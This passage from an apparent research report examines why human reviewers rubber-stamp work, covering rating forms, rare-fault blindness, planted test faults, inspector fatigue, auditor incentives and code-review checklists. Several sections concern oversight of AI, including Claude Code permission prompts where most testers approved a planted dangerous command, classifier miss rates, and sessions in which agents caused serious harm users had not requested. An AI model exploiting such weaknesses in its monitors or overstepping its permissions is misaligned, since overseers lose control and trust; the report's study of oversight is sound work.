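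The less consistent raters were lenient in that they gave lower harm scores, with a correlation of −.65 between inconsistency and average score. PluriHarms has no right answers, so it can't show whether they missed more faults. People can reasonably disagree about harm, and Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores. All 100 raters used the same scale, so the data also can't show whether a different form would have made them stricter.

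### When a rater cannot tell

Some rating questions require knowledge that raters don't have. InstructGPT's raters originally had to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violence or insulted a protected group.

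Another remedy is to let raters say they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, and advise developers not to penalise raters for using it. They did not test the option, and in survey experiments by Cruz and colleagues, a "not sure" option did not reduce acquiescence. Such an option may still help find bad questions, since a question that many raters can't answer probably needs rewriting.

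All three systems from 2022 let raters indicate that they were undecided, but left those responses out of at least part of the analysis or training. Suppose raters judge that 8 of 100 conversations break the rules and 82 do not, and are unsure about the other 10. Leaving out the unsure ones gives a violation rate of 8 in 90, or about 9%. If all ten in fact broke the rules, the true rate is 18%. A second, better-informed opinion would also be most useful for the cases that raters find hardest.

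DeepMind used one kind of "neither" answer in training. Raters choosing between replies could mark all of them as low quality, which let them record that even the best reply wasn't good enough. The researchers then trained the reward model to give those replies negative scores.

Time pressure may also lead raters to answer without much thought. Sparrow's researchers limited raters to five rules per conversation when re-rating, to avoid tiring them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting realistic time limits, reviewing unusually fast ratings and paying raters in a way that doesn't penalize careful thought. But speed is a weak sign of carelessness, since it had almost no relation to accuracy among the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures. A more direct test is to repeat 5% to 8% of a rater's items, at least 20 items later, and compare the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that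 repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. Repeating items would expose random clicking, but not a rater who approves everything.

### Expert criteria and AI judges

In more recent work, experts often write the criteria and an AI model applies them. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or deducts points if an AI model judges that the answer meets it. An answer might gain points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or lose them for recommending a dangerous dose.

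Criteria like these leave less room for a judge to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend giving human raters concrete examples and separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. Some criteria add points and others deduct them, so a judge that marks criteria as met too readily would both award and deduct too many points. Whether the total ends up too high depends on the mix of criteria. A judge that overlooks dangerous doses, however, gives bad answers higher scores than they deserve.

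AI judges can accept a lot of faulty work or almost none, depending on the task. The AI overseers in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues accepted almost none of the faulty recommendations, but they always had the evidence on screen. Sparrow's rule model, an early AI judge, had a harder task. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, it would rate the rule-breaking one as more suspicious 85% of the time. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that is a d′ of about 1.5, and a model set to flag 10% of the sound conversations would approve about 43% of the rule-breaking ones. Current models may do much better, but the calculation shows that a judge with a respectable score can still miss many faults.

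Developers often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that high agreement means little if the human verdicts were poor. Suppose human raters approve 60% of faulty answers, as the careful raters in the illustration do. An AI judge that caught every fault would disagree with them on 60% of those answers, and would look worse than a judge that copied their mistakes. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the judge on answers with known faults and counting how many it accepts.

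## How much approval comes from workload, pay and rare faults?

Reviewers may approve too much because they are tired, because their employer rewards speed, or because they rarely find anything wrong. Any of these could produce a long run of approvals even on a well-designed form, and a new form would then help little. Much of the evidence comes from work in which the form stayed the same while something else changed.

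### When faults are rare

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how many bags contained a target. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, people became four times as likely to miss a given target, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that radiologists and airport screeners show it too, so professional training doesn't prevent it.

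Missing more faults when they are rare is partly good sense. With equal stakes, β, the strength of evidence at which a reviewer should object, is 1 when half the items are faulty, 9 when a tenth are, and 99 when one in a hundred is. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the best leaning is

c = ln(β) / d′

For the reviewer in the earlier examples, whose sensitivity (d′) is 2.12, that policy gives these results:

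| Share of items that are faulty | Faults missed | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 49% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 87% | 0.06% |

So when one item in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer who reads everything and considers a missed fault and a false objection equally bad would let through 87% of the faults. Anyone who counted only the missed faults might take this for rubber-stamping. The policy is wrong if missed faults do more harm than false objections, as they usually do in security and medicine. If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful, β falls back to 1, and the reviewer should miss only 14% of faults while raising about 143 false objections per 1,000 items.

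Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that hit and false-alarm rates both typically fall when targets are rare, which suggests that people want more evidence and also stop searching sooner. Stopping sooner can lower d′ as well, because reviewers can't suspect a fault in a paragraph they haven't read. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. In some circumstances people also get so used to pressing "absent" that they press it before they have finished looking. An undo button might let reviewers correct some of these premature responses, but not the misses caused by mind wandering.

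People are more likely to miss a fault when its particular kind is rare, not just when faults in general are rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds wrong dates in AI-written memos may still overlook a rarer fault, such as an invented court case.

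Attempts to make people slow down or look harder have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that helped was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. According to Becker and colleagues, telling people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at made no difference, and filming them improved detection in general but did not change the gap between rare and common targets. An approval form that locks its "approve" button for ten seconds also forces a delay, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

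Changing the question worked better, up to a point. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people had to pick an item in every display, and the vast majority had no target. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step asking whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. Comparative judgement may have the same limit in oversight. A reviewer might correctly pick out the most suspicious of ten AI answers and then approve it anyway, because suspicious answers nearly always turn out to be fine.

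### Planting faults

If reviewers miss faults because they seldom see any, an organisation can show them more. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training.

Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, and Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls. In the control condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T and nobody got feedback. The other condition added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw the added displays in one block, and half of those displays contained a T. For other students, all 50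 contained a T and were scattered among the real displays.

Both arrangements helped the students find more targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. This suggests better sensitivity, not just a greater willingness to say "present". The students also took longer to decide that a display had no target, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

However, when students in the later experiments had to look for either a T or an O, the planted displays helped them most with whichever letter those displays contained more often. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's attention to similar-looking items but did not make them inspect more items overall. An organisation that plants only arithmetic errors may therefore teach its reviewers to find mainly arithmetic errors. Feedback was not the main cause of the benefit, which seems to come from people believing that targets are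 common.

Making faults seem common takes a lot of planting. The 50 scattered displays tripled the number of targets, from 25 to 75, and raised their overall share from 10% to 25%. Suppose a queue of 1,000 items contains ten faulty ones. To raise the share of faulty items to a target t, an organisation must plant x items, where

(10 + x) / (1,000 + x) = t

Raising the fault rate to 10% takes 100 planted faults, and raising it to 25% takes 320, which adds almost a third to the reading. A second reader may be a reasonable alternative. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. However, the evidence that a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect is mixed, and adding one doubles the work.

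Even if planted faults don't make anyone more careful, they measure how careful people are. The organisation knows the right answer for each planted item, so it can calculate the share that a reviewer catches. The 95% margin of error on that share is roughly

±1.96 × √(H(1 − H) / n)

where H is the share caught and n the number planted. For a reviewer who catches 60%, the margin is 21 percentage points with 20 planted faults and 10 points with 100. That is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers on a few weeks' data, but good enough to find a team that catches almost nothing. As in any such test, the organisation also needs to count objections to sound items.

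### Later in the day

Restaurant inspectors use the same form all day, so the form alone can't explain why their results change as the day goes on. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska, an Illinois county and a New Jersey county. They compared inspections of the same establishment by the same inspector on different occasions, which removes fixed differences in inspectors' strictness and kitchens' cleanliness.

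Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 11% fewer after three hours. They also cited 5.0% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Ibanez and Toffel predicted these overruns from how long the previous inspection of the same place had taken.

Fatigue and wanting to go home seem to affect inspections differently. As inspectors worked more hours, their inspections got shorter and they cited fewer violations per hour on site. When they were at risk of finishing late, they shortened the visit by about 4% but found violations at about the same rate. The risk of finishing late affected citations for minor violations, such as improper use of gloves, but had no detectable effect on those for the critical violations that contribute most directly to food poisoning. Fatigue seemed to reduce citations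 for both kinds, though the evidence was weaker for critical violations (2.86% fewer per hour, significant only at the 10% level).

Inspectors do not seem to visit the dirtiest kitchens first. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, found almost no relationship between an establishment's violations at its previous inspection and the order of visits. The establishments likely to keep inspectors late had worse records than the others, with 3.1 violations at the previous inspection compared with 2.3. Kitchens are also unlikely to get cleaner as the day goes on. Inspectors thought it more plausible that they get dirtier, and the analysis controlled for the time of day.

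Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors don't invent violations, because each citation needs evidence. On that assumption, every lost citation is a real violation that went unrecorded. But the data can't show whether tired inspectors failed to see the violation or saw it and decided it wasn't worth an argument with the owner.

The effects are real but modest. Inspectors cited an average of 2.42 violations per visit. By the 2017 version's estimate, removing the effect of earlier inspections that day would raise the total by 3.1%, and removing the effect of late finishes would raise it by 1.4%. However, the inspectors made three visits or fewer on 82% of their working days, so their job was very different from that of someone who approves 300 AI outputs in a shift.

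Inspectors' previous visits also affected how many violations they cited. Each violation at one establishment raised the number cited at the next by about 1.7%, and a marked deterioration at the first raised it by about 8%. A marked improvement had no detectable effect. This looks like a field version of the planted targets, since inspectors who have just found something wrong find more afterwards.

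Ibanez and Toffel suggest limiting the number of inspections per day or spreading them more evenly, which health departments could often do without extra cost. Longer breaks between inspections on the same day made no measurable difference. An organisation that can't reduce the workload could review its riskiest items at the start of the shift.

### Ninety-seven per cent of permission prompts

Programmers who use AI agents now do some of the most repetitive approval work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

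Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. OpenAI says the automated reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the actions that reach it, so a high approval rate can occur without boredom.

A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People are evidently willing to say no even when they have an "approve" option. But plans come less often than commands and raise questions of taste as well as safety, and rejecting a plan may be the normal way to ask for changes.

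Anthropic also ran a test with planted faults, in which it paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automated classifier that Anthropic was considering as a replacement blocked 89% of the same commands.

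Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain that decline, but so could rarity, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts reasonably expects another. An experiment could distinguish the two by testing breaks, which would reduce fatigue without changing the expectation, and extra planted commands, which would change the expectation without reducing fatigue. Neither a long session nor a long run of harmless prompts explains why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start.

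Low stakes may explain some of those early misses, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. Some testers may also not have understood the command. Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected safe prompts, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they rejected 3% of safe prompts, matching the 3% of all prompts that users reject, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their leaning (c) about 1.5, strongly toward approval. If they rejected safe prompts at the same 13.6% rate as unsafe ones, their d′ would be zero.

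Many users avoided some or all requests for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. A standing rule gives users even less chance to object than a careless click does, but at least it doesn't produce a record that looks like a human check.

Anthropic concluded that software should do most of the checking, and in August 2026 it made the classifier the default for several of its plans. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because agents that stop less often get more work done. Its evidence from real use is also weaker than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for,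 compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

The classifier also has a threshold for blocking actions. In the earlier tests, a quick first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of real overreaching ones. Adding a slower second check cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. When almost all actions are safe, developers are under the same pressure as human reviewers to tolerate missed faults in exchange for fewer interruptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which leaves human reviewers with fewer prompts and more reason to read each one.

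### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A reviewer can also approve an item they know is faulty. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Their experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors and added back-checks, in which someone else repeats a measurement to check the first report. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully. Rest or training in spotting faults would not have had the same effect on auditors whose income depended on not reporting them.

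The experiment changed several things together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the back-checks. Ibanez and Toffel list it among several studies in which inspectors' strictness depended on who hired them, how many competitors they had, or whether they hoped to sell the client something else. A form can make this worse, as the disclosure checklist did among Dutch auditors hired by the company's management.

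Back-checks change the effort rule from earlier, under which a reviewer objects when the chance of a fault times the value of catching it outweighs the extra work (p·B > k). If somebody rechecks a share r of the reviewer's approvals and each missed fault that turns up costs the reviewer a penalty P, the rule becomes

p·(B + r·P) > k

In the earlier case, where B is 3 and k is 4, the reviewer never objects. Rechecking 10% of approvals with a penalty of 70 adds 7 to the bracket, so the reviewer now objects to anything with more than a 40% chance of being faulty. But if the rechecks cover only approvals, the reviewer's safest course is to object too often, so somebody has to recheck objections too.

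Pressure from an employer can be stronger than a small bonus like the one that failed to improve the crowdworkers' accuracy on emissions figures. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, partly because their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this for fear of scrutiny from above.

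Targets like these can make almost any form ineffective. A longer rubric might make matters worse, because staff who must clear a fixed number of cases would have less time to look at each one. The remedy is to stop rewarding volume, or to count only cases that pass a recheck.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers checking a computer's recommendation may assume that the computer knows better than they do. The EDPS paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. Like a 97% approval rate, this could be due to blind trust or a good system.

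Experiments that give people wrong recommendations are more informative. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made worse choices when wrong recommendations came with limited but easily understood explanations. An explanation that is easy to follow does not necessarily help a reviewer notice a mistake.

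Deference makes people more likely to follow the machine's recommendation, whether that is to approve or reject. If the AI suggests rejecting a loan, a deferential reviewer rejects it. But when people review an AI's own outputs, deference usually leads to approval, because agreeing with the machine means approving its work.

The EDPS paper suggests that people record their own judgement before they see the system's. On the emissions task, a worker would find the figure in the table before seeing the AI's answer. Disagreements would be obvious, and the worker could not approve a figure without looking for it. But the worker would then do the whole job, so the AI would save hardly any time. An organisation could use this method on only a random sample, to estimate how often its reviewers change their minds to agree with the AI. The paper also recommends training with examples of the system's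 failures, which research has found can reduce excessive trust. If the low-prevalence results carry over, the benefit may fade once reviewers return to a queue where failures are rare.

### What the European rules cover

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

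These duties deal most directly with deference. They cover less directly an overseer who understands the system well but has seen 500 correct outputs in a row, or whose manager wants another 500 reviewed by midday. "Support" could include a reasonable workload, but organisations have to work that out for themselves. DLA Piper, a law firm, points out that organisations also control how much time reviewers get and how managers measure productivity.

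The EDPS paper covers more of the causes. It warns that overseers become less vigilant when errors are rare, and recommends second reviewers and simulated anomalies, citing the airport system as an example. It also calls for enough time to review, stable contracts and fair wages. But it offers no legal interpretation, so a company can't use it to determine what the AI Act requires.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned many of these ideas into its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions with about 40 items. Institutions fill in the form themselves, and every tick counts in their favour. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance test, which removes one reason to tick boxes falsely, but answers to some items would still be far more informative than others.

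| Checklist item | Would it expose rubber-stamping? |
|---|---|
| Regular planted anomalies, with accuracy and speed recorded | Yes, because it counts missed faults |
| Periodic tests of operators without the system's help | Partly: it shows whether they can judge a case, not whether they still do so with an answer on screen |
| Two independent reviewers for high-stakes decisions, and a record of disagreements | Partly: two people who approve everything never disagree |
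| Audits of a sample of decision logs | Only if the auditor decides each case again |
| A measure of how often operators override the system | Not alone: DLA Piper notes that almost no overrides could mean a good system or too much trust |
| A maximum workload per shift | No: any number satisfies it |
| Training, written duties and an accessible override button | No: operators can have all three and never check anything |

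Sampling logs is less useful when faults are rare. If 1% of 5,000 decisions are wrong, a 10% sample, the checklist's example rate, contains about five wrong ones, too few to estimate how many the operators miss. The auditor also sees 99 sound decisions for every faulty one, so is prone to the same low-prevalence effect as the operators. Planted anomalies avoid both problems because the organisation chooses how many to plant and already knows the correct answers.

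However, the item on planted anomalies applies "whenever testing can be performed without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals", and an organisation that doesn't want to know the result could avoid the test by deciding that this is never possible. One way round this, used in Anthropic's test, is to change only what the reviewer sees and make sure that approval has no effect.

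Some other checklist items could change reviewers' working conditions but reveal nothing about their work. Under these items, operators should rotate between tasks, have no other tasks while they supervise, and rest after emotionally demanding decisions. Under the checklist, organisations should also measure average reaction times, but the time emissions workers spent had almost no relation to their accuracy.

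The supervisor adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention isn't ready for use. This is sound advice, but it means that operators should supervise only systems whose faults are rare, and people are worst at finding rare faults. As a system improves, human checking therefore depends more on planted faults or something equivalent.

The checklist's largest gap is pay. It calls for protecting operators from reprisals when they halt the system, but no item covers how the organisation pays them or whether they have to meet volume targets. It also calls for an independent audit but doesn't cover who chooses the auditor. An organisation could satisfy every item while paying operators by the case, as long as it set some limit on cases per shift. The checklist would be harder to satisfy on paper if it required a few numbers: how many cases an operator handles per hour, what share of their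 pay depends on volume, and how many of the last 100 planted faults they caught.

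## Which forms lead reviewers to find more faults?

By 1985, a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory had spent several years testing a new way to review designs for an aircraft's flight software. Usually, designers sent reviewers a mass of documents three or four weeks ahead, gave a presentation and then invited comments. In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985) explain why this let so many errors through. Reviewers had more to read than they could manage, often nobody was responsible for any particular part, and the designers waited for others to raise problems. Reviewers who were unsure of their role or felt intimidated could "avoid potential embarrassment by saying nothing", and their silence looked the same as satisfaction with the design.

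### Questions that leave no room for a yes

Parnas and Weiss reversed the roles by having the designers ask the reviewers written questions. Each reviewer got a questionnaire on one aspect of the design that suited their expertise. Someone who knew the aircraft's devices, for example, checked whether the designers' assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device with a newer one.

They also worded the questions so that reviewers had to use the document to answer them. One was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" They had considered asking whether such an assumption existed, but thought this made it "too easy to say 'yes.'"

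One function in the flight software reported whether the system was in a particular mode. It could work only if the software could always detect the mode, and the designers had listed this among their assumptions. A reviewer who gets the "which" question has to find that line. If the line is missing, the reviewer can't complete the answer and has found a fault without having to volunteer a complaint. Reviewers also had to justify accepting a design decision as well as rejecting one, which evens out the effort of the two verdicts. (The rule was not absolute. Another question on the same questionnaire asks whether the assumptions describe a function's effects on other functions, and a reviewer could simply say yes.)

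Clements (2000), in *Active Reviews for Intermediate Designs*, gives further examples of how to turn a conventional question into an instruction:

| Conventional question | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Are exceptions defined for every program? | Write down the exceptions that can occur for every program |
| Are the programs sufficient? | Write a short program that uses the design to do a given task |
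| Is the performance of each program adequately specified? | Write down each program's maximum running time and the shared resources it may use |

These instructions give reviewers nothing to agree with, so a habit of agreeing can't produce an approval. A lazy reviewer can still write something careless, but a colleague can check a running time against the document much more easily than they can check a tick.

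Parnas and Weiss say they found many more errors than they would have with a conventional review. But they had no comparison group using the old method, and they changed the questions, meetings, choice of reviewers and documents all at once.

### One reviewer, one kind of fault

Porter, Votta and Basili tested part of the idea in an experiment with 48 graduate students, published in 1995. Porter and Votta then repeated it with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, as reported in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. The reviewers worked in teams of three, and each had up to two hours to look for faults in a specification, the document that sets out what a piece of software must do. One specification was for a water-level monitoring system and the other for a car's cruise control. The researchers had not planted any faults, but had found 42 in the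 first document and 26 in the second.

Some teams got only a description of the types of fault to look for. Others also got a general checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" The researchers had compiled it from several industrial checklists. In the remaining teams, each member followed a step-by-step procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault. One member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

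The table shows the average share of known faults that a team found.

| | No method | General checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

On the water-level document, professional teams found an average of about 7 of the 42 faults with the checklist and about 18 with scenarios. The checklist was no better than having no method, and among the professionals it was significantly worse, although each of their averages comes from only two inspections.

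The scenarios did better than the checklist even though they covered only about half of the faults it covered. Basili, Green and colleagues report in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* that students who used scenarios found more faults of their assigned class and were no worse than the others at finding the rest.

Porter and Votta's results cover only real faults, so they can't show whether the scenario teams also made more false objections. Part of the improvement could come from reviewers being more willing to object. The team meetings after the individual reading did not help. In discussion, professional teams found about 5% of the known faults for the first time and lost about 7% that a member had found alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Porter and Votta suggest that some reviewers forgot what they had found or let their colleagues talk them out of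 it.

Other researchers have not always reproduced the advantage. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the experiment with the original team's materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better (*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, 1997). Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich mention two failed replications with students (*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, 1999). The researchers who ran them thought the students knew too little about the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. A pooled analysis of five such experiments favoured scenarios overall, but the size of the effect was very uncertain.

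### Better instructions or a better division of labour?

With scenarios, reviewers get instructions on how to look for faults, and each team member looks for different ones. If teams find more faults mainly because their members look for different things, an organisation could keep its tick boxes and divide them among the team.

Basili and colleagues tried a related method with software developers at NASA. Each reviewer read a specification in the role of someone who would have to use it. The tester wrote a test for every requirement, the designer sketched a design, and the user drafted a manual. A tester who can't write a test for a requirement has probably found one that is too vague.

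The researchers combined the results of individual reviewers into simulated teams of three, with one reviewer for each viewpoint. In the main run in 1995, teams using their normal method found 48.2% of the planted faults in documents on everyday subjects, such as a cash machine, and teams using viewpoints found 62.4%. On documents about NASA's own work, the figures were 79.3% and 85.3%. In an earlier pilot study, the gain was smaller on the everyday documents and almost zero on NASA's.

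The figures for individuals help to separate the two explanations. On the everyday documents, the average reviewer found 24.6% of the faults with the normal method and 32.1% with a viewpoint. If three reviewers each find a share h of the faults, and what one finds has no bearing on what the others find, together they should find

1 − (1 − h)³

which is 57% for the normal method and 69% for viewpoints. Both kinds of team fell short of this, because some faults are easier to spot and several people spotted the same ones. The shortfall was 9 points with the normal method and 6 with viewpoints. So by this rough calculation, most of the 14-point improvement came from individuals finding more, and only about 3 points came from less overlap between them.

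However, every reviewer used their normal method first and read from a particular viewpoint two days later, so some of the individual improvement may come from practice. Basili and colleagues chose this order because they thought learning the new method would change how people used the old one.

Laitenberger and colleagues avoided that problem at the German company Bosch Telecom, where 60 developers reviewed code in pairs, using both methods in varying order. In the viewpoint method, one member of each pair read as a tester and the other as a code analyst. Judging by the published effect sizes, the viewpoint pairs found about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points more of the faults than the checklist pairs in the three runs. The 9-point difference was not significant even by the lenient standard the researchers used. The viewpoint method also took less time per fault found, although the readers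 had to draw diagrams or write test cases as they went.

The closest test of instructions alone is Lanubile and Calefato (2004), *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*. They gave 43 graduate students either reading scenarios or checklists that focused on the same viewpoint, so only the step-by-step guidance differed. They found no evidence that the guidance helped the students find more faults or find them faster, and the students were happier with the checklists.

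Together, these experiments support giving each reviewer a narrow job more strongly than they support prescribing each step. An organisation with a 20-item rubric and four reviewers might therefore do better to give each reviewer five related items than to have all four complete the whole form. But it could no longer compare four verdicts on the same item, and the other reviewers would be less likely to catch a fault that one missed.

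### When a list helps

General checklists have also had weak results since the 1990s. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, most of them experienced developers, reviewed a code change that contained two security flaws. The code wrote sensitive information to a log in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

The reviewers fell into four groups. One got no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two were told the same and also got a checklist, on which they had to mark each item yes, no or irrelevant. One of these groups got a general security checklist, and the other got a short one tailored to this change and its flaws.

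| | Found the leak in the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security issues (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Also given a general checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Also given a tailored checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws raised the share they found from 12% to 54%, across both flaws and all three groups that got the request. Adding a checklist made no measurable difference. Braz and colleagues write that the request made detection eight times as likely, but that figure compares odds, and the share of flaws found rose about four and a half times. Reviewers who know that the researchers care about security may also raise more false alarms about it, which these figures don't include.

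Comments from people who missed a flaw help explain why even the tailored checklist did so little. One checklist user didn't know that MD5 was weak and judged it a good choice. That person would tick an item about strong encryption in good faith. But the list did help some people. One had overlooked the data going into the log and went back to check after seeing the item about it.

A checklist can also do harm, and the data in Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, look worse for checklists than the published conclusion. Twenty computer science students reviewed a 156-line program with 18 planted errors, ten with a checklist and ten without. Akinola and Osofisan report no significant difference between the groups, having combined each group of ten into four simulated teams. Their table of individual results gives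 these averages:

| | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 46% | 33% |
| False objections per person | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Minutes spent | 59 | 42 |

The difference in errors found has a p-value of about 0.005, based on the individual results. Both groups made about the same number of false objections, so the checklist users seem to have been worse at noticing faults, not just more reluctant to report them. They also stopped 17 minutes sooner on average. Perhaps they felt finished when they reached the end of the list, though the study can't show this. It also had only ten people in each group.

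Task difficulty may matter too. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues gave 70 developers, most of them new to code review, a plain checklist, a checklist that guided them through the code step by step, or no help. The guided checklist helped with a small code change, while the plain one helped with one of the large changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss magazine Horizons that on complex code the guided checklist "limits the individual approach". But overall the team found no strong link between the type of help and performance, and the developers caught few faults whatever help they had.

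A very long list helped restaurant inspectors in Florida, where a handheld device reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Using records from 2003 to 2009, Jin and Lee (2013) found in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* that inspectors with the device detected 11% more violations. Akinola and Osofisan, by contrast, repeat the advice that a checklist should fit on one page, with about 25 items.

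One likely reason for the difference is that the hard part for an inspector is remembering to check for all 1,000 possible violations, and a list solves that problem. An inspector who remembers to check a refrigerator's temperature needs only a thermometer to find the fault, but a software reviewer who remembers to check whether two parts of a design are consistent still has to compare them, which takes most of the effort.

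When reviewers check whether a scientific paper includes all the information it should, their task is closer to the restaurant inspector's. In 2019 Chauvin and colleagues tested an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard for reporting clinical trials. Each of 119 early-career researchers, who had never reviewed a trial, completed a training module and then used the tool on one manuscript. Chauvin's team compared the results with the journals' ordinary peer reviews of the same manuscripts, and two specialists decided which items were inadequately reported.

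| | Ordinary peer review | Novices with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items flagged | 20% | 86% |
| Adequate items flagged | 23% | 39% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Leaning (c) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

(The last two rows follow from the first two.) The tool users objected much more readily, and their false objections rose from 23% to 39% of the adequate items. But they also became much better at telling inadequate items from adequate ones, which the ordinary reviewers could not do at all. The comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because nobody had asked the ordinary reviewers to go through these items, and their silence about an item counted as approval. Parnas and Weiss saw the same weakness in design meetings. The result also concerns only missing information, and a trial can report everything on the list and still be badly designed.

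### Critiques written by an AI

An AI model can point reviewers to possible faults in a particular piece of work, which no fixed list can do. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not. In 2024, OpenAI trained a similar model, CriticGPT, on code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

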